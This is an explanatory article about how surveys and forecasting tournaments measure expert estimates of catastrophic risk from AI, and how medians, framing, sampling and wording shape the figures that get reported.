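# Reporting expert disagreement about AI catastrophe

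## How far apart the estimates are

Researchers, forecasters and company heads now routinely estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome such as human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or death on a mass scale. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), for "probability of doom", and often don't specify which outcome they mean or by what date. The estimates differ enormously. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his below 0.01% in 2024, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his above 99.9%. Officials and newspaper readers usually see a single percentage or a narrow range instead, and how much they think experts agree depends heavily on how someone reduced the many estimates to that figure or range.

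One widely quoted figure, 5%, comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. The final version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. About 15% of the people the team reached took part. The survey was the largest of AI researchers at the time. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) has since reported on 4,260 researchers, but that survey asked about worries and priorities instead of probabilities.

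Each respondent in 2023 saw only part of the questionnaire. A random group of 1,321 answered the most general question about extinction, which set no deadline and asked for the probability of future progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey's results page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the raw data to compare chatbots' answers with people's. He found that the respondents' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. These opinions are three years old, which is a long time in AI, and figures from 2026 appear later.

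### Median, mean and skew

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their average. The invented answers 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% reproduce both of the survey's figures, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If the 60% were changed to 90%, the median would stay at 5% but the mean would rise to 22.2%. The median depends only on which side of the middle each answer falls, so answers of 6% and 99% affect it equally.

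Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the same survey's questions about dates, that a mean far from the median is a sign of strong skew. Here the skew is upward, with most answers near the bottom of the scale and a minority much higher. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, also indicates this skew. Kauk puts it at 23 percentage points. If the answers followed a symmetrical bell curve with that standard deviation and a mean of 16.2%, about a quarter of them would be below zero, which is impossible.

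The estimates also have a gap near the middle. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. Since the median was 5%, at least half gave 5% or less, which leaves at most about 3% in between. People evidently favor round numbers. Because the median sits at the edge of this gap, the headline figure would have doubled if about forty of the 1,321 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%. Other respondents answered a variant of the question, and 51% of them gave 10% or more, which put their median at 10%.

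A median can also stay the same while opinions change. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% all three times. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, compared the individual answers. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least an even chance had risen from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The mean then fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Grace also warns against reading "median 5%", which is the probability given by the researcher in the middle, as "5% of researchers expect disaster".

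The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, is better for showing how much people differ. In the invented set of five, it runs from 1% to 15%. Adamczewski calculated it for a real survey's answers about when machines will be able to do all human work. The median respondent gave this a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048. The interquartile range ran from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of the respondents put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. Earlier graphs of the survey had shown a random handful of individual forecasts next to the average curve. Adamczewski replaced those forecasts with a shaded band for the middle half, and he was surer of this than of any of his other changes.

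The interquartile range, the middle 90% and the standard deviation are all measures of spread, the differences between one person's estimate and another's.

### Doubt, disagreement and different readings

Readers can easily mistake a spread in experts' estimates for doubt among the experts. Suppose a hundred experts all put the chance of some event at 50%, and in another group of a hundred, half answer 0% and half answer 100%. Both groups average 50%, but everyone in the first agrees that the event is a toss-up, while everyone in the second is certain and half of them are wrong. A minister who hears only "50%" cannot know which group is advising her. She ought to treat them differently, because the first group needs evidence, whereas with the second somebody should find out why each half is so sure.

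Real survey answers can look like the second group's. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents gave, or that their answers implied, for machines being able to do every occupation by 2080 or by 2100, he found one big cluster near zero and another near 100%. The average of those answers looks like the opinion of someone unsure, but few respondents were unsure. The extinction answers are mostly at the low end, with a long, thin tail of higher ones. In Kauk's figures, about 95% of them are 70% or lower, so there is no large cluster near 100%.

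Individual respondents were also uncertain, as their answers to the question with five outcomes show. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both the extremely good outcome and the extremely bad one. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave the extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Sorting respondents into optimists and pessimists would hide this overlap.

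Two people may also give different numbers because they have answered different questions. Suppose two researchers both think that extinction has a 2% chance and that a lasting loss of human control, with humanity still alive, has a 10% chance. If one counts only extinction and the other counts both outcomes, the first writes 2% and the second writes 12%. The data then show a disagreement, although the two differ only on what the question covers. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that it is not entirely clear which outcomes respondents imagined. Some of them wrote comments about risks other than extinction, and she suspects that literal extinction makes up a low share of the probability.

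The lowest answers are also ambiguous. Grace would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. As she says, this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. But it makes a large difference to the ratios between estimates. Chances of 1% and 0.0001% are less than one percentage point apart, but the first is ten thousand times the second, and the ratio may be what matters for a danger to everyone alive. Because each person gave only one number, it is impossible to tell how much of the spread comes from different views of AI and how much from different readings of the question.

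### False consensus

A summary creates false consensus when it makes experts seem to agree more than they do. False consensus usually takes one of three forms, and all three have appeared in summaries of the 2023 survey.

The simplest error is to report one number as the view of a whole group. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction*, a popular retelling, said more than 1,500 researchers believed there was a 5% chance of superhuman AI causing human extinction. But nearly half of those who got the main question put the chance at 10% or more. The retelling also left out disempowerment, the other outcome in the question, and so presented the answer as being about extinction alone. The news site IFLScience made a smaller error by calling the 5% the mean prediction. The estimates were so skewed that the real mean was more than three times as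 high.

A narrow range can mislead more than a single number, because it appears to show how much researchers disagree. The three wordings of the extinction question had medians of 5%, 10% and 5%, but on the main question almost nobody gave an answer between 5% and 10%. If a report says that researchers put the risk "between 5% and 10%", readers will naturally assume that most researchers' answers fall in that range. Confidence intervals can be misread in the same way. They describe how far the average of a sample may lie from the average of the whole group, so they shrink as more people reply, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. Grace and colleagues explain this under one of their own graphs, where the band around the average forecast was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample had grown, not because the forecasts had converged.

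The phrase "experts say" is misleading because it attributes a single opinion to a group. Even careful writers use similar wording. Adamczewski's recommended description of the automation results includes the interquartile range and the words "substantial disagreement among experts", but the shorter version he offers for less patient readers begins "Surveyed experts think it's unlikely (20%)" and omits the disagreement. He acknowledges this loss, and notes that even "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because no respondent directly answered a question about 2048.

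O'Donovan and colleagues blame the surveys, arguing that asking researchers for predictions will "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. This is a fair complaint about what happened to the 5% figure, but it is less fair to the survey. Grace and colleagues printed a chart of 800 individual answers and released the anonymised data, which Kauk needed to calculate the spread. Most of the masking happened later, when other people summarised the results. Part of the objection still holds, because a respondent who can only enter a percentage cannot explain that some other danger seems more pressing, or that the question makes little sense.

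The opposite error is false balance, the impression that experts are more evenly divided than they are.

### Estimates that nobody can check

Every figure given so far is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Someone who says 5% should be as willing to bet on the event as on drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to count.

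Subjective probabilities can be tested when there are many forecasts and outcomes to compare. If a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about one in twenty of them. Human extinction can happen at most once, and it would leave nobody to check the forecasts. A test also needs a date by which the event must happen. The main question of 2023 had none, so another year without disaster does not refute even the highest answers.

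The spread is therefore one of the few pieces of evidence about how good the answers are, and it is not encouraging. Grace and colleagues reason that when respondents give very different answers, only a limited number can be close to the truth. They add that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes quite accurate, but they leave open whether that holds here. In the *FAQ*, Grace asks readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates and says it is usually better to study the problem more closely than to act on the exact figure. She makes the more modest claim that the answers, whichever turn out to be right, show that some people who work in AI worry about it destroying humanity. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would have been reassuring if it were true.

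## Whose estimates are counted

The 5% median comes only from people who publish at technical AI conferences. Skilled forecasters have given a median below 0.4%, and the audience at a Harvard talk gave a median near 50%. Differences between the questions explain some of that gap, but a large gap remains even when everyone answers the same question.

### The persuasion tournament

The best evidence for this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments but usually aren't specialists in the subject. Some of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research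 agency, and others had a certificate from the company Good Judgment.

The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. As Hadshar describes in an account written with the institute, the forecasters went through four stages of deliberation. The institute gave them incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. One of the questions was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the medians:

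- superforecasters: 0.38%
- experts on nuclear and biological risks: 2%
- AI experts: 3%
- experts on existential risk in general: 4.75%

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', and the general existential risk experts' is more than twelve times as high. A journalist could have taken either 0.38% or 4.75% from the same tournament and reported it accurately as the view of a well-qualified group. The groups were small, though. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on particular risks and only 15 on existential risk in general, and the confidence intervals around the experts' medians are wide. (Those counts add up to 162. Hadshar divides the 169 into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.)

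The groups argued for months, but *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports "little convergence after extensive debate". If the groups had disagreed only because they had read different things, the debate should have brought them closer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organizations, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

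The median of a mixed panel therefore depends on how many people the recruiter picks from each group. Suppose every superforecaster answered 0.38% and every AI expert 3%. A panel of 51 superforecasters and 49 experts would have a median of 0.38%, and replacing two of the superforecasters with experts would raise it to 3%.

### Safety leaders and a lecture audience

People who have chosen to work on AI risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey about extinction and disempowerment. They were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and in existential risk more widely. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it, so such a group will lean toward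 high estimates. The summary of the results includes a similar warning.

The highest figure comes from a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares gave the talk himself. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in the survey both before and after the event. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band before the event and in the 60% to 80% band afterwards. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience selected itself and that people may have felt pressure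 to agree with the speaker.

The three surveys and the tournament asked about different outcomes and deadlines:

| Group | People | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Part of a group of 59 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts, 2022 | 15 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
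| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | 89 | As for the researchers, if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | None | 40–60% |

Only the tournament's rows are directly comparable. The question to the safety leaders didn't mention AI, so a respondent could have included nuclear war or a pandemic. Disempowerment also accounts for much of some people's answers. One leader, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Respondents to the Harvard question had to assume that nobody would do much to restrain the companies, which probably pushed answers up. The two 2026 surveys also came after more than two years of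 rapid progress in AI. The deadline seems to matter less, since a separate group of 655 researchers in the 2023 survey answered the same question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

Kestin and Soares also asked their audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a statement other pollsters had used word for word. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. In a 2023 national poll of US voters, 70% had agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% had. Some opinions may have changed between those dates, but probably not enough to explain why one Harvard sample agreed more than twice as often as the other.

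### Who replies to a survey

A survey of a whole profession avoids the problem of hand-picked guests, but the people invited still decide whether to answer. The response rate is the share who do. A low rate skews the results only if those who reply think differently from those who don't. This is called participation bias, and a larger sample doesn't remove it.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and the response rate was 15%. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance. If about 17% of the researchers who held that view had replied, and about 13% of everyone else, researchers as a whole would be evenly split, and with any wider gap the true median would be below 5%. So a modest difference in willingness to reply could have raised the reported median. The finding that a sizable minority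 is worried is less sensitive to such differences. On the same question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance. Even if those people had been three times as likely to reply as the rest, about one researcher in six would still hold that view.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections to the survey soon after the results appeared. Grace responded to many of them in the *FAQ* from AI Impacts.

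People who fear AI may have been keener to take part. Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and by offering $50, after a trial in which payment clearly raised the response rate. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't be the reason for the headline figure.

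Skeptics might still have avoided the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the magazine that he had read the questions and declined. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, though Grace notes that extinction first came up on the third page, when many of them had probably already left. She estimates from an informal poll that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refused because of their opinions, and says the effect would be small. If all of those people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall only from 58% to 53%. But the 10% is little more than a guess, because the poll had only twelve replies.

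Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that other busy senior people would too. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as invitees in general. This hardly affects the result, because 59% of the highly cited researchers who replied gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as among all respondents. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had been in their field for 20 years or more.

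Mitchell's other objection is stronger. The survey covered six publication venues but left out the main AI ethics conferences. Grace replied that her team had added four venues since 2022 and found similar opinions there, but none of the four specializes in ethics. The results can therefore represent only authors at technical AI venues, and nobody knows how much the median would change if the survey included people who study AI's effects on society.

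Dietterich also complained that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. The question with five outcomes did require this, but the main extinction question did not, and its median was the same. His doubt that respondents had done "a careful risk analysis" is better supported, since the survey took about 16 minutes and nobody had to justify a number. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. That is a fair description of the main question, but one of the other versions specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and its median was higher, at 10%.

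### Who pays

The magazine's critics also distrusted the funding. Grace and colleagues name two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several backers of AI Impacts, including Open Philanthropy, promote effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while deliberately introducing it.

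This is a good answer to a charge of slanting the results. But sponsors can also influence which questions researchers ask, and a funder worried about extinction will naturally pay for surveys about extinction. Readers then see many estimates of that danger and few of others. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a recommended grant of $1,071,000 to the institute behind the tournament for a later panel of AI experts. Yet that institute's superforecasters produced the lowest median in the table, so taking money from a worried funder does not commit an organization to publishing alarming numbers.

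Grace and colleagues report that Baobao Zhang and others surveyed authors from two of the same conferences in 2019, and that 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022. Either the year or the sample may explain the difference, which is much smaller than the gap between superforecasters and existential risk experts.

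### Track records

If one group had proved better at forecasting, its estimate might deserve more weight. The tournament included shorter-term questions partly for this reason, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on these questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary of that report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, puts the most and least accurate groups only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted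 no change and one that extended the current trend.

Superforecasters and experts had equal scores overall, but on some questions about AI and climate technology, experts expected faster change, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Four questions were about AI's results on three tests of knowledge and reasoning and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did better than most forecasters expected. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

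The results on AI are a reason not to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% simply because of their general record, but they only weakly support the experts' 3%. All four questions depended largely on how fast AI systems improved, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests. Someone can also be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about whether it will kill everyone. When the institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero.

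### The Millennium Prize question

Mathematics has since provided a more dramatic test. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy who make regular forecasts about AI for the same institute. In August and September 2025, 277 of them answered a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had a recognized solution at the time. The question was how likely it was that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by each of three dates. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on that round, gives these results:

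| Date | Median expert | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

A quarter of the experts gave AI at most a 30% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it at least 81%. Those with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low estimates thought the problems needed deep new concepts, which AI seemed unable to produce. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

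About a year after the survey, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports. The agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The work took 88 hours, according to TechSpot, and included a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

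Even so, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Forecasting Research Institute's interview with the forecaster Dan Mayland, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives the institute sole authority to award the prizes. At least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept the result. The only prize awarded before the survey took more than seven years. Where AI only assists, five specialists would have to agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without it. Mayland therefore put the probability at 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

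This makes the experts harder to judge. Many of those with low estimates cited the two-year rule, so an estimate of 3% for 2027 may have reflected doubt about meeting that rule in time as much as doubt about AI. Someone who thought AI incapable of such mathematics will get the same excellent score for 2027 as someone who expected the proof in 2026 but knew the rules left too little time. The forecasts for 2040 are a better guide to what people thought of AI, because the rules leave plenty of time.

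If the Clay Institute recognizes the Navier–Stokes proof by then, an expert who said 81% will have given this outcome 2.7 times the probability that an expert who said 30% did. A reader who had trusted the two equally should then favor the first by odds of 2.7 to 1. This is modest evidence, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. The proof would be stronger evidence against some of the reasons behind the low numbers. Anyone who thought such problems would remain beyond AI for decades would have been wrong, whatever percentage they gave.

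The question also can't show which group to trust, because all kinds of experts, the superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts, though it does separate individuals within each group. It doesn't test anyone's view of catastrophe either, which depends on what powerful AI does and how people respond to it. A better test of the groups' views on AI progress will come in 2030, the next date on which many of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

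## How the question is asked

Researchers can get very different estimates from similar people by changing the wording of a question or the form of the answer. The best evidence comes from surveys that assign respondents different versions of a question at random, because the groups then differ only by chance. Comparisons between separate surveys are weaker evidence because the respondents also differ.

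### Worries and probabilities

In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) ran the survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues later analyzed. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, summarizes the views of 4,260 respondents. One open-ended question was "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, who did most of the work of sorting the answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk.

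The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. This neither contradicts nor confirms the UCL figure of 3.4%, because the UCL figure is a share of people and the AI Impacts figure is a probability. If a hundred researchers all thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction, but 97 of them worried more about something likelier, such as job losses, the UCL question would give 3% and the AI Impacts question would give a median of 5%. The UCL figure shows that few researchers think of existential risk first when asked for their greatest worry, but it doesn't follow that the others are unconcerned.

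The results for misinformation suggest how much an open question lowers the share of researchers who report a concern. Misinformation came up in 8.8% of the written answers, yet Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% of researchers in the same survey were concerned about misinformation and fake news. They apparently chose from a list and could pick several items, because the three largest percentages add up to 201%. In the 2023 survey, 1,345 researchers rated eleven worrying scenarios one at a time, and Grace and colleagues found that 86% thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. More than 30% gave one of those two ratings to a scenario in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals were not set right. That is about nine times the share who mentioned existential risk in the UCL survey, though some of the difference may come from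 the samples. Grace and colleagues also point out that a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the ratings don't show which the respondents meant.

Karanam's result also depends on her categories. She used 50, so no topic was likely to have a large share, and even the most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. She had separate categories for worries about keeping AI under control or aligned with human values (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%. The true share is probably a little lower, because some answers belonged to more than one category (the percentages in her table add up to about 137%). Karanam acknowledges that more people worried about control or alignment than the 3% counted under existential risk, and that subjective judgment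 shaped the categories.

Participation may also have affected the results. Grace notes in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the UCL survey had a 4% response rate, compared with 15% for her own survey.

Questions that ask people to agree or disagree produce another kind of percentage, the share of respondents who agree. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone could reasonably agree with that whether they put the chance at 2% or 60%. A newspaper that printed 3.4%, 5% and 36% in one chart of "expert concern" would be comparing three different things.

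### Four versions of the extinction question

In 2023 AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' results page, and the other figures come from Grace and colleagues.

| What respondents estimated | People | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
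|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second row should not be higher than the first. If humans lose control of an AI system and it wipes them out, then advances in AI have caused extinction. The first question also covers other routes, such as someone deliberately using AI to make a weapon, so its probability must be at least as large. Yet respondents gave the narrower event a higher median and mean probability. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If both sets of answers had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, the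 figure for the main question, chance would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means in fewer than one survey in a hundred. A more likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an event easier to picture. Respondents to the general question had to think of causes themselves, and some may not have thought of this one.

The last row shows a larger effect, but only in the mean. The median is 5%, as it is for two of the other questions, but the mean is only 9%, even though "extremely bad" sounds at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Respondents also had to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task, which should raise the risk if anything. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must leave room for the good ones, whereas someone asked only about extinction can answer 60% without considering what the other 40% consists of. Grace and colleagues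 describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but not for the means.

They also describe the last column inconsistently. It is the share of respondents who gave "at least" a 10% chance in the abstract, "10% or higher" in a chart, and "greater than" 10% in the main text. The difference matters because many people answer exactly 10%. In the second row, the median is exactly 10%. If 51% of respondents had given more than 10%, the median would be higher, so the 51% must include people who answered 10%, and "10% or more" is the correct description.

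Changes in wording don't always affect the answers. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize research on AI safety, half the respondents saw reducing bias in AI systems as an extra example of such research. Their answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

### Years or probabilities

The survey used two question formats to ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the two formats gave very different results. One random group gave the probability that this would be possible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other said how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average probability reached 50% after 34 years in the first group and after 17 years in the second.

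Consistent respondents would give the same curve whether they were asked for a probability or a number of years. Someone who expects even odds in 17 years should say a little over 50% when asked about 20 years, but the fixed-years group's average for 20 years was still below 50%. This may be because asking when the chance will reach 90% seems to imply that it will. Respondents could write "never", but nothing in the question suggests this. The researchers replaced "never" with 100 million years so that they could still fit a curve.

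The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups. The fixed-probabilities group alone would have given 2040, and the fixed-years group 2057, so the published date depends on how many people received each format. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can move forecasts by ten to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same, and here it moved them by 17 years.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than for every task. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much. They note that the respondents asked about occupations first estimated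 when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem further away. The forecasts may also differ because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Some respondents seem not to have understood the format. About 200 gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a 30% chance of reaching a milestone within ten years but only a 20% chance within twenty. The researchers removed those answers because any milestone reached within ten years has also been reached within twenty.

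Comparisons over time are safer if the format stays the same. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, so both groups in 2023 expected the milestone sooner than respondents had a year earlier. The format's effect on estimates of catastrophe is unknown, because no respondent was asked by what year the chance of extinction would reach a given level.

### Percentages or odds

The largest effect comes from an experiment with members of the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. In one version, people first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the estimates in this version were almost a million times lower. For comparison, a millionth of 5% is 1 in 20 million.

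The experiment changed two things at once, so the effect could come from the "1 in X" format, from the examples or from both. Percentages may exaggerate small risks, because people asked for one naturally think of whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%, which is large for a truly remote event. But the lightning example may also influence answers. It suggests that X may be in the hundreds of thousands, and people who know little about the subject may simply choose a number of about that size.

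If AI researchers responded in the same way, their 5% might really mean a tiny probability. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in the *FAQ*. A person whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. If 5% meant less than 1%, the many answers of 10% or 50% would also be hard to interpret. And respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. If people lowered their estimates whenever they thought about other rare events, those who had thought most about the subject should have given the lowest figures.

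The argument about rounding is convincing and is a good defense of the median. The comparison between people who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had thought a little is weaker, because worry may have led people to think about it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge when discussing another question. Grace also says that, to her knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment with AI researchers. Their mathematical training may or may not make them less susceptible to the effect. If many people have no settled probability in mind and work one out from the scale in the question, rounding would not explain the result and neither format would show what they "really" think.

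### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens. The institute's panel of AI experts made several between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. With today's population, that is over 800 million people. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale in two different futures. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median answers were:

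| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold, although from a very low base.

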